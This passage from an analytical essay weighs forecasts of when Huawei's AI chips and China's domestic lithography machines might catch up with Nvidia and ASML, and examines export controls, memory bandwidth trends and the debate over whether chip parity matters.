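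Futurum's stronger claim, that controls would no longer constrain Chinese AI, conflicts with other forecasts. Rhodium Group projects that the United States will have 3 to 17 times China's computing power in 2030, with much of that range depending on how strictly Washington enforces its controls. Futurum also said that cutting off immersion DUV machines could delay escape velocity past 2030, but in May 2026 it saw no political coalition that would enforce a cut-off. McGuire expected Congress to pass such a ban by the end of the year, although extending it to Europe and Japan would still require their governments to agree.

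*Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, from the investor newsletter Convequity, forecasts something closer to real parity. In it, Huawei's 950 equals Nvidia's Hopper generation, the 960 equals Blackwell, and the 970 aims to equal or beat Rubin. Nvidia introduced those generations in 2022, 2024 and 2026, so Huawei's lag would shrink from four years to three and then two. At that pace, the lag would reach zero in 2030, sooner than almost anyone else predicts.

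The first two steps are partly right. The 950DT has more memory bandwidth than the H100 but only half its FP8 speed. The 960PR should come close to the first Blackwell chip in FP4, with about 8 PFLOPS against 9, and the 960DT should beat it on bandwidth, with 9.6 TB/s against 8. The third step does not hold under Huawei's own targets, since the 970 would have about 14 PFLOPS in FP4 against Rubin's 35, and 14.4 TB/s of bandwidth against 22. Without that step, there is no steady trend towards 2030.

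Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, writes that "the effective gap is narrowing" through advanced packaging, optical networks and the joint design of hardware and software, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). He is comparing whole systems, so he could be right even if the gap between individual chips widens.

### Why the lag might shrink

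Huawei has a large home market almost to itself, partly because of a government decision. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told leading technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and to cancel existing orders, according to InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*. Nvidia had held about 90% of the Chinese market before the American controls, and Huang put its share at 50% in May 2025. Xu now claims that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

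Demand is so strong that Huawei has postponed a full expansion abroad. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in a single data centre. That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60%, citing a shortage of components.

A market like this lets a company sell mediocre chips at good prices and spend the proceeds on better ones. It also gives SMIC a reason to keep running a difficult process, and manufacturers improve yields largely through practice. Futurum estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips grew almost 14-fold in nine quarters, to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. That was only about a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

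The newsletter Geopolitechs adds that the change may be permanent. Once Chinese customers and programmers have settled on domestic chips and software, Nvidia may find few buyers in China even if Washington lifts its controls.

State money supports the weaker parts of the supply chain. Beijing identified AI hardware as a national weakness in a 2017 plan and has since provided investment funds and subsidies. SMIC is among the main recipients, and the money helps cover the cost of its low yields.

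But Huawei isn't short of customers or money. It already sells everything it can make, so more demand mostly raises its prices. Extra revenue will speed up its roadmap only if it can buy the scarce inputs, high-bandwidth memory and advanced lithography machines, which export controls are meant to block. Money can also help Chinese suppliers develop substitutes, but Blablová and Rahman expect each of these obstacles to take years of work even with very large subsidies.

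Followers also benefit from knowing what works. Nvidia has shown that four-bit arithmetic (FP4) is useful, that two large dies can work as one chip, and that fast links between chips are worth their cost. Huawei can adopt these ideas without paying for the experiments that failed. It added FP4 two years after Nvidia did.

The best evidence that Chinese engineers can design a leading chip is the BR100, which Biren announced in 2022. Its rated FP16 speed was 1.02 PFLOPS, against 0.99 for Nvidia's H100 of the same year, so on paper it was briefly the fastest AI chip in the world. Biren had designed it for TSMC's factories, but American restrictions then cut the company off from TSMC, and it never made the chip in large numbers.

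If China gained access to manufacturing as good as TSMC's, its designers might need only a few years to reach the leading edge. So far, good design has not made up for the lack of such manufacturing. Guo Ping, chairman of Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that Huawei was closing the gap through chip architecture. He compared it to Apple, which started behind in processors and succeeded through redesign and software. But Apple could have its designs made by the best manufacturer in the world.

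AMD's position is more like Apple's, since it can use TSMC and study Nvidia's products. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's lead in performance, but not by enough to threaten its dominance. A follower can take a long time to catch up even when it uses the same factories as the leader.

Optimists often add that outsiders have underestimated Chinese chipmakers before, but the underestimate of Huawei's 2025 output is weak evidence of how fast Chinese factories are improving. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman cited a reported target of 400,000 Ascend chips for the year and warned that actual production might be lower. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000. However, a teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Analysts had missed how many foreign parts Huawei could stockpile and smuggle.

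Some errors have gone the other way. Blablová and Rahman listed an Ascend 920 as the likely leading Chinese chip of 2025, though its specifications were not yet available. The roadmap Xu presented that September went from the 910C to the 950, with no 920.

None of these reasons removes the need for better manufacturing, so the case for 2035 rather than 2040 or later depends heavily on what Chinese factories can do after 2030. Chinese engineers have built a prototype EUV machine, but Epoch AI does not expect domestic machines to be ready for chipmakers until after 2030. Even if they arrived in 2031, SMIC would have only a few years to start making chips with them and catch up with a competitor that was still improving.

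### Extrapolating memory bandwidth to 2035

Memory bandwidth gives the simplest argument for parity in the mid-2030s. In 2025 Huawei's best chip had 3.2 TB/s and Nvidia's had 8, a gap of 2.5 times. If bandwidth kept growing at the rates that Blablová and Rahman found, 24% a year in Chinese chips and 13% in others, the time to parity would be

$$t = \frac{\ln(8/3.2)}{\ln(1.24/1.13)} = \frac{0.916}{0.093} \approx 9.9 \text{ years}.$$

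Counting from July 2025, that gives mid-2035. The companies' plans allow an early test of the forecast. The 970 should have 14.4 TB/s in late 2028, and Epoch AI's median estimate for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, now expected the same year, is 31 TB/s.

| | Huawei, TB/s | Nvidia, TB/s | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 3.2 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Late 2028, from the trend | 6.8 | 12.3 | 1.8 |
| Late 2028, from the plans | 14.4 | 31 | 2.2 |

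The gap projected from past growth roughly matches the gap in Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, but only because the projection underestimates both companies' planned bandwidth by more than half. Under those plans, Huawei's bandwidth would grow by 54% a year from 2025 to 2028 and Nvidia's by 47%. If those rates continued, Huawei would match Nvidia in late 2046.

An error of 0.4 in the gap therefore moves the date by 11 years. The date depends on the difference between two growth rates, so when they are close, a small change in either has a large effect. Rubin Ultra's bandwidth alone could decide the result. If it were no higher than Rubin's 22 TB/s, the same calculation would put parity in early 2032.

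The choice of past data matters just as much. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured doubling times for memory in Nvidia's best chips that amount to growth of about 23% a year. With that rate instead of the 13%, catching up would take about 75 to 200 years.

The 13% is probably too low because it describes non-Chinese chips in general, while parity depends on the best one. In Blablová and Rahman's list of leading chips, Nvidia's memory bandwidth rose 37% a year, from 0.9 TB/s for the V100 in 2017 to 8 TB/s for the B200 in 2024. Huawei's first Ascend 910 had more than 1.2 TB/s in 2019, when the V100 was still the leading Western chip. China was therefore ahead on this measure in 2019 and fell behind over the next five years, although the averages show it catching up during that period.

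Bandwidth also improves in jumps, when a new generation of memory arrives, so whether China seems to be catching up depends on when the gap is measured. When Rubin is on sale and Huawei's best chip is the 950DT, Rubin has 5.5 times as much bandwidth. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists 9.6 TB/s for the 960DT, which would cut the gap to 2.3 times once that chip appears. An analyst who fitted a line to the data at the end of 2026 could conclude that China was falling far behind, and a few months later that it was catching up fast.

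Trends like these are therefore weak evidence for or against China catching up by 2035. A more useful question is whether Huawei can get the memory its next chips need. Futurum thinks Chinese high-bandwidth memory is one generation behind the leaders and will reach the next standard, HBM4, by 2028, while Epoch AI thinks it is two generations behind. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei will struggle to deliver the 970's 14.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth on time, at least with memory made in China.

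## The dispute over whether parity is needed

In June 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, that his company's individual chips were a generation behind American ones but that nobody needed to worry. He said Huawei used mathematics to make up for its chips' physical limits and combined chips in clusters to make up for the weakness of each one. If that works, when a Chinese chip matches Nvidia's best matters much less than the forecasts suggest.

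The opposite view is that hardware still decides who leads. Its best-known statement is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic. He argued that China would have the most powerful AI only if it could get millions of advanced chips, however good its engineers were.

### The case that weaker chips can suffice

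Schneider's (2025) annotated translation of Ren's interview, *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, points out an apparent contradiction. Ren admitted that Huawei's chips were "one generation" behind, then said that with stacking and clustering its computing results matched the state of the art. Both statements can be true if the first is about single chips and the second about whole systems. Schneider also warned that Huawei and Beijing have a motive to play down their chips, because Washington may give up controls more readily if it thinks Huawei is weak. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, published by Asia Society, suggests that Ren was not being modest, because Chinese practitioners a year later put the gap at about two generations.

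Jensen Huang made a similar case to Patel in April 2026, but based it on electricity rather than mathematics. He argued that because AI work runs in parallel, a country with spare power can connect four or ten times as many old chips. The United States is short of power, so Nvidia has to get as much work as possible out of each watt. China, in Huang's account, has empty data centres already connected to power, so it can use electricity less efficiently. He added that most progress in AI has come from algorithms, and that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese.

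The position of Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is harder to determine because his views come from leaked minutes of an investor meeting, which neither he nor the company has confirmed. DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the remarks went viral, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. The suspension suggests that the company took the leak seriously, but it does not prove that every line of the minutes is accurate.

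Zhang summarises the minutes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Liang estimated that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and said it had got comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. He considered Huawei's 950 SuperPoD comparable with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price, and thought the main problem was that Huawei could not make enough of them. But he also attributed every gap with the United States, in talent, models and applications, to a shortage of computing power. Liang seems to believe that China needs many more chips but can manage without chip parity.

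One identity joins these arguments:

$$\text{useful computing power} = N \times P \times U \times A$$

N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of each, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak achieved on a real workload. A is algorithmic efficiency, which is 1 for a baseline method and 2 for a method that reaches the same result with half the arithmetic. Because the factors multiply, the other three can make up for a low P. Nvidia's B300 is about 4.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950 in FP8. Twice as many chips, 1.5 times the utilisation and 1.5 times the algorithmic efficiency would together offset that difference.

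Ren's argument about clusters and Huang's about electricity both depend on using more chips. Figures from Blablová and Rahman show how much electricity that would take. Huawei's 910C does about 1.1 TFLOPS per watt in FP16 and Nvidia's B200 does 2.25, so the Huawei chip needs about twice the power for the same peak speed. Matching Nvidia's whole output for 2026 would take about 30 million 910Cs drawing 21 gigawatts, not counting cooling. Futurum puts all the AI computing deployed worldwide in 2025 at 13 gigawatts, but it thinks China's grid has plenty of room. Chip supply is the bigger problem, since 30 million is 20 times the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

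Patel raised this objection. Huang replied that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips in its record year, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 800,000. He also called 7 nm chips "essentially Hopper", the H100's generation. But the last chip Nvidia made at 7 nm was the A100 of 2020, as McGuire notes, and Huawei's 950 has half the H100's speed in FP8. Combining chips into clusters also does not increase the supply of chips.

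Better software raises U, which cannot exceed 100%. If a chip reaches 30% of its peak on some job, even perfect software would make it only 3.3 times as useful. According to Zhang, DeepSeek is adapting its models to Huawei's chips with its own programming language, which reduces its dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's software layer, and lowers performance by only 1% to 2%. Liang expected the remaining software problems to be mostly gone within a year.

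The most hopeful arguments that China does not need chip parity depend on algorithmic efficiency, because it has no known limit and improving it requires no chip factory. The Wire China places DeepSeek's advances within a 12-year trend in which better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* reports that some people concluded from DeepSeek's success that, if efficiency improves this quickly, a leading AI developer does not need huge numbers of the newest chips, and controls on those chips are based on a mistake.

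### The case that hardware still decides

Amodei wrote his essay a week after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose apparently low cost helped cut Nvidia's share price by about 17%. He thought the cost was roughly what people should have expected. DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million on the training run for V3, the model R1 was built on. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions to train 9 to 12 months earlier. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be behind the American models by about a factor of two in computing power. On those assumptions, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much to train as the American models of a year before.

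Amodei also thought that R1 had arrived when catching up was unusually easy. Companies had only just begun to teach reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Raising the budget for that stage from $100,000 to $1 million was enough to produce large gains. He expected fewer companies to keep up once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions.

Cheaper training does not lead companies to buy fewer chips, in his account. They spend the same money or more and get a better model. American companies can do this with DeepSeek's ideas too, and the identity shows what happens then. Divide the follower's useful computing power (F) by the leader's (L), and any algorithm that both of them use drops out:

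$$\frac{N_F P_F U_F A}{N_L P_L U_L A} = \frac{N_F P_F U_F}{N_L P_L U_L}$$

The follower gains on the leader only through methods the leader does not have. DeepSeek publishes much of its work, while the leading American labs keep more of theirs secret, so ideas probably spread more easily from China to America than back. Epoch AI similarly argues that an algorithm that needed less memory bandwidth would ease Huawei's shortage of HBM, but also Nvidia's.

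Finding better algorithms also takes chips. DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 is based on 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at $2 an hour. Allen, in testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, pointed out that this covers only the final, successful run, not the hundreds of earlier experiments. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. If all of them had been used for V3, the final run would have taken about 56 hours. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) adds that DeepSeek had a cluster of 10,000 A100s from before the controls, and suggests that its later efficiency may be partly due to that head start.

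Running a model also takes chips, and every user and AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks) adds to the demand. Patel's example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. A million copies of such a model used for hacking are far more dangerous than a thousand, and the number of copies depends on chips. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, predicted in 2025 that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but thought America's larger stock of chips would matter more for economic growth and technological leadership. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, argues that the computing power spent on running models now also drives progress in AI, although he thinks China is good at running them efficiently.

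### How the two sides answer each other

Huang's main reply is that China needs only enough computing power, regardless of how much America has. He told Patel that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of capacity, that China had plenty of such capacity, and that China had already passed the threshold Patel was worried about. Patel denied that any threshold exists, since every extra chip helps to train a slightly better model or run more copies of it. Much of their disagreement arises because Huang is thinking of a fixed task that China either can or can't do, while Patel is thinking of a race.

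Another reply is that scarcity teaches engineers to be efficient. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that American controls might be speeding up Chinese progress for this reason. Liang made a similar point in the transcript that circulated as The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, saying that American companies never learn to keep costs down because they don't have to. If he is right, Chinese companies keep some of their advantage in efficiency even after they publish their methods, because American companies can read about an efficient method and still not bother to use it.

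Amodei would expect the leader to pursue efficiency too, since a company with more chips can use the same saving to build a larger model. He also denied that a shortage of chips explained DeepSeek's success, because the company's supply in early 2025 was not much worse than that of American labs. Heim and Sihao Huang added that serious restrictions on AI chips had begun only in October 2023, too recently to be called a failure.

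By mid-2026 the shortage was harder to deny. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. The figure reported a year and a half earlier was 50,000, so at least one of the two is probably wrong. Amodei had judged V3 to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Liang put the lag at 12 to 18 months, and those who think hardware is decisive would expect such an increase. But the two estimates come from different people, and Liang was asking investors for money.

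Liang's lag and his twentieth of the computing power fit together surprisingly well. McGuire reports that the computing power used in frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If algorithms also improve fourfold a year and everyone shares them, the leader's useful computing power grows about 17-fold a year. A company with a twentieth of it is then behind by

$$\frac{\ln 20}{\ln (4.2 \times 4)} \approx 1.06 \text{ years},$$

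or about 13 months. With a slower rate of algorithmic progress that Amodei's team estimated in 2020, 1.68-fold a year, the lag is 18 months. The match is closer than such rough inputs deserve. Still, it suggests that DeepSeek's results do not require better algorithms than its rivals have, which helps the hardware side. It also suggests that a 20-fold shortage of computing power costs only a year or so, which helps the other side, at least where a year does not matter much.

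Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complains that Huang makes two claims that are hard to reconcile, that Nvidia's chips are far better and that China already has all the chipmaking capacity it needs. Chinese developers go to a lot of trouble to get Nvidia's chips, which they would not do if Huawei's were good enough in practice. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's Liang told investors that his competitors needed such chips more than he did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He was buying Huawei's chips mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry.

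### Which kind of parity each goal needs

| Goal | Chip parity | System parity | Output parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train one competitive model | no | roughly, for one large cluster | no |
| Serve China's own users | no | no | no, but output must keep up with demand |
| Sell chips abroad | yes, on price and power use | helps | no |
| Keep pace if AI automates AI research | no | helps | yes, or close to it |

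Training a competitive model takes one very large cluster for a few months. The 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to put in a single data centre would supply 384 million chip-hours in 100 days. On paper, that equals 192 million H100 hours, or about 69 times V3's final run, which used H800s (H100s with slower links). At McGuire's rate, frontier training runs grow about 18-fold in two years, so a Chinese company could stay within reach of the leaders using chips half as fast as Nvidia's from 2022. The cluster would have to run reliably, and DeepSeek would have to set aside most of it for a single job. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang wants to train more on domestic chips and expected Huawei's first training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

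Chinese developers may run out of money before they run out of chips. Liang told investors that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, while China's best use tens of billions. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the American ones even if it spent all its new funding on computing power. Blablová and Rahman also concluded that weaker hardware makes frontier training much more expensive but does not prevent it. They saw another problem in China's division of its chips among dozens of developers, because 20 clusters of 10,000 chips cannot easily do the work of one cluster of 200,000.

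To serve its own users, China needs enough chips to meet their demand, whatever America has. Ren seems to have this goal in mind. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, he told President Xi in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. China could reach that target without matching any Nvidia chip.

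How many chips are enough depends mostly on how much agents are used. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026. Suppose each ran a 70-billion-parameter model for 125 people at once, at 57 tokens a second per person. In the ideal case, with no time lost on the KV cache or on reading prompts, the chips would together produce almost 200 trillion tokens a day, or about 140,000 for every person in China. Few people could read that much, but an agent running continuously at the same speed would use up one person's share in 41 minutes.

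In November 2025, Ren told contestants at a programming competition that the world would have too much computing power rather than too little, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025). So far the opposite has happened. Huawei cannot fill its orders and is raising prices.

Of China's goals, selling chips abroad comes closest to requiring chip parity, because foreign buyers can choose Nvidia. They also have to pay for the 910C's extra power without China's cheap electricity. Software matters more abroad too. Huang expects buyers in the Middle East and the global south to prefer whichever chips run popular models best out of the box, and he told Patel that it would be a "horrible outcome" for America if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first.

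Companies that use Chinese chips would also face legal risk even if the chips improved. Schneider notes that in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate export controls. At the end of that year, McGuire found no evidence of a Chinese-owned data centre abroad with a large cluster of AI chips. He estimated that the 35,000 GB300s the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year.

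China could export AI services instead, since customers of an online service never deal with the hardware. ChinaTalk reads Liang as expecting something like this, with America keeping the most capable models for now and China producing tokens cheaply for the world. That would require low costs and a large surplus of chips, so China would need something closer to output parity.

### If automated research comes before parity

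Output parity matters most if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. A country with ten times as much computing power could then run ten times as many AI researchers. Liang is already working towards automating this research. He told investors that DeepSeek's next model should above all help the company build the one after it, and that progress might become "non-linear" as a result.

A lead in chips could then produce a lead in algorithms too. Suppose, for illustration, that automation raises the leader's yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from fourfold to 16-fold, while the follower, with fewer chips, manages only eightfold. The follower would fall behind by another factor of two in A each year, on top of its shortfall in hardware. The leader would also have strong reasons to keep its discoveries secret, so A would no longer cancel out. A lag of 13 to 18 months, which a chatbot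 company can tolerate, might then keep growing.

Amodei had this possibility in mind when he wrote that a temporary lead could become a durable one. Futurum expects American controls to stop working by 2028. It says defence and intelligence analysts would keep them even if China is sure to catch up eventually, because they care about the advantage America builds up in the meantime.

Chip parity in the 2030s could come too late to matter. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. With 2026 nearly over, only 2027 remains. If AI can automate its own research by 2027 or 2028, parity in 2034 or 2036 would come six to nine years afterward. Even Huawei's first Ascend with stacked logic, expected in 2030, would arrive after that automation had begun. The chips that mattered would be those already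 running, and Rhodium Group projects a 12-fold American lead in 2027 if Washington enforces its controls strictly.

Patel pressed Huang on these "few critical years". Huang answered that if the next few years are critical, America should make sure that the world's AI models run on American technology. Patel replied that running on American chips would not stop a Chinese model from attacking American software, and Huang conceded that there was no guarantee either way. Huang also called it childish to assume that selling China any chips now would mean losing everything. Patel had not assumed that. He had argued that each additional chip helps a little, a point Huang largely left unanswered.

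The argument from timing faces stronger objections. More chips speed up research only if a shortage of chips is holding it back. Liang said that exploratory research needs very few chips and depends on ideas, and that time was the main obstacle to collecting high-quality training data. If automated researchers meet the same limits, a 12-fold lead in computing power might produce much less than a 12-fold lead in progress. Automated research could also help Chinese engineers design better chips and software, although they would still need years to build the factories.

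The forecasts of automated research could also be wrong. If automated research arrives in 2040 instead of 2028, China has time to rebuild its whole supply chain first, and the chips its factories can make in the 2030s matter again.

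## When China could make its own lithography machines

China's chipmakers print all their advanced chips on machines from ASML. If Chinese companies could replace those machines, export controls would be much less effective. Domestic immersion DUV machines would let SMIC make many more of the chips it makes now, and domestic EUV machines would let it make denser ones. Forecasts for domestic EUV machines range from 2028 to 2044, largely because they describe different events. A prototype may produce its first working chip ten years before a factory can use such machines to make chips in volume.

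### What engineers have to build

A lithography machine needs a light source, optics to shrink and focus the circuit pattern, and a stage that moves the wafer under the beam. The wafer is coated with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light hits it. Immersion DUV machines use laser light with a wavelength of 193 nm and focus it with glass lenses. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb it, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors.

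ASML makes EUV light by firing a carbon dioxide laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Each droplet turns into a plasma that gives off the light. Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of it, so after ten mirrors less than 3% is left to reach the wafer. The source therefore has to be very bright. ASML's delivers close to 600 watts, while a team at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100, according to Asia Times. With a sixth of the light, each exposure takes about six times as long.

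A second Chinese team, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into usable EUV light. The commercial standard is 5.5%, so Lin's source would need 1.6 times as much laser power for the same output. His team thinks it can reach 6% in theory. But the 3.42% is a laboratory result, and a factory also needs a source that runs for months without failing.

The optics may be even harder. A subsidiary of the German company Zeiss supplies ASML's EUV mirrors and has no other customers. StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*, based on a Reuters investigation, lists precision optics as the main technical problem Chinese engineers still face.

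The stage has to be both fast and accurate. ASML's best immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour, or one every 11 seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. They align each pattern with the layer below to within 2.5 nm. This alignment error is called overlay, and it matters most in multipatterning. In December 2025 SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, won a government contract for a simpler DUV machine with an overlay of 15 nm, six times that of ASML's best machines.

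China also depends on Japan for photoresist. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the kind that immersion machines use, as James (2026) notes in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. They have barely started on photoresist for EUV. A Chinese factory that used only Chinese machines could still have to stop production if Japan stopped selling it photoresist.

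A lithography machine that is slow and often breaks down can be useful as a prototype, but not for production. Chinese announcements often leave out speed. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes a machine from Hangzhou that can draw lines 8 nm wide with an electron beam. It draws each circuit point by point, which is far too slow for making AI chips in volume, but Chinese media presented it as a way around ASML's near-monopoly.

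Learning to use a new machine also takes years. When a wafer comes out faulty, engineers can only find out whether the lithography machine or some other step caused the fault by running real wafers. ASML did this work with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which also invested in the company. ASML had arguably pre-commercial EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use them in commercial production until 2019. Canon and Nikon, two experienced Japanese lithography companies, never got EUV machines into commercial production.

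### A forecast based on ASML's history

The most detailed public forecast is *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote with the publication The Substrate in June 2026. It gives dates for when two kinds of Chinese machine will enter large-scale commercial use: immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips, and EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips.

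The forecast uses two methods, both of which assume that China will take as long as others did. The first counts the years from when the global industry began work on a technology to its commercial use, and adds them to the year China began. The second matches China's best current machine to the most similar older ASML machine, and adds the years that ASML and its customers needed from there.

| Milestone | Method | Time taken outside China | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
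|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | Industry history | 1988–2018, 30 years | 2002, SMEE founded | 2032 |
| | | 1991–2018, 27 years | 2011, SMEE's first DUV machine | 2038 |
| | Matching machines | 2007–2015, 8 years | 2025 prototype | 2033 |
| | | 2007–2018, 11 years | 2025 prototype | 2036 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Industry history | 1997–2020, 23 years | 2015, national industrial plan | 2038 |
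| | | 1997–2020, 23 years | 2021, serious work begins | 2044 |
| | Matching machines | 2008–2020, 12 years | 2025 prototype | 2037 |
| | | 2006–2020, 14 years | 2025 prototype | 2039 |

TSMC began commercial production at 7 nm with immersion DUV in 2018 and at 5 nm with EUV in 2020. In 2015 ASML released the NXT:1980Di, an immersion machine good enough for 7 nm. The midpoint estimates for China are 2035 and 2034.5 for immersion DUV, and 2041 and 2038 for EUV. The AI Futures Project concludes that forecasters should start from the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, and that anyone who predicts either in the 2020s needs strong reasons.

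The industry-history method is the weaker of the two, because its result depends on which year counts as the start. SMEE's first attempt, in 2002, failed to produce a DUV machine, and the government launched a second attempt in 2008. Counting 30 years from 2008 moves the earliest DUV date from 2032 to 2038. SMEE also started almost from nothing, while ASML inherited years of research from the electronics company Philips.

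Matching Chinese machines to earlier ASML ones is the better method because it starts from what Chinese engineers have built, but the match relies on press reports. The 2025 DUV prototype came from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. The AI Futures Project compares it with ASML's machines of 2007, while the *Financial Times* compared it with the NXT:1950i, which ASML first shipped in 2009. Using the 2009 machine would move the forecast two years earlier, to between 2031 and 2034.

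The ranges from this method are also too narrow. They reflect doubt about which dates in ASML's history to use, but none about whether China will work at ASML's speed. Dividing ASML's times by a different pace gives a much wider spread:

| China's pace compared with ASML's | 7 nm with immersion DUV | 5 nm with EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as fast | 2037–2042 | 2043–2046 |
| The same | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
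| 1.5 times as fast | 2030–2032 | 2033–2034 |
| Twice as fast | 2029–2031 | 2031–2032 |

To have EUV in commercial use by 2030, China would have to do in five years the work that took ASML 12 to 14 years, working about 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast.

### Whether China can go faster than ASML

The AI Futures Project treats its dates as a starting point and lists reasons to adjust them, but doesn't estimate how much any of those reasons would change the dates. One reason to expect faster progress is that China knows which approach works. ASML tried liquid xenon in its light source before it settled on tin, and Chinese engineers can skip that step. This probably saves only a modest amount of time in the forecasts that match Chinese machines to ASML's, because they start counting at 2006 or later, when much of the exploring was over. Most of the remaining years went into making the machines reliable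 and the light source bright enough, and China has to do that work too.

Chinese projects have also hired people from ASML. People involved in the EUV project told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. Hiring from competitors has worked in chipmaking before, when Liang Mong Song and engineers who came with him from TSMC and Samsung turned SMIC into a serious competitor. ASML says a former employee in China also took some of its data, though it doubts that the loss did much harm.

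The EUV prototype also contains components from old ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers, which the project bought through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take such components apart and rebuild them. These parts let engineers test a whole machine before Chinese suppliers can make every piece of it, but nobody can equip multiple factories with second-hand parts.

Hired engineers and second-hand parts should not very much change forecasts that match China's 2025 prototype to a past ASML machine, because the prototype already reflects their help. Without them, it would probably have resembled an older ASML machine, and the forecast would have been later. They justify an earlier date only if they help more with the remaining work than they have so far.

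State funding is a clearer difference between China's effort and ASML's. ASML's suppliers had to convince themselves that EUV would be profitable, while China's main chip fund plans to invest about $48 billion in its current phase, with lithography as one target. Demand is also much greater than ASML had at first, and the AI Futures Project thinks demand from Chinese factories could exceed 100 machines a year. But CSIS warns that this kind of state funding often produces duplicated projects and exaggerated claims, because local governments and companies compete for Beijing's attention. In March 2026, senior Chinese chip executives similarly complained that China's equipment industry was "small, fragmented, and weak".

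AI could be the most important adjustment, and its effect can't be estimated from ASML's history. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which AI agents can already help write. Better simulations could replace some experiments, and automated laboratories could run the others faster. But people still have to polish the mirrors, run the wafers and wait to see which parts wear out. If AI eliminated the time spent on design but the other half of ASML's timetable stayed the same, China would go twice as fast and reach commercial EUV in 2031 or 2032.

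Chinese engineers are also working on other ways of making EUV light. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to use a particle accelerator with a circumference of 100 to 150 metres. This source could be very powerful, but it is still an academic project.

There are equally good reasons to expect slower progress. ASML could rely on suppliers that were already world leaders, such as Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers. Many of China's suppliers grew out of university research and have little experience with commercial production. SMIC is a less experienced partner than TSMC, and export controls limit which other advanced tools it can use to test a new lithography machine.

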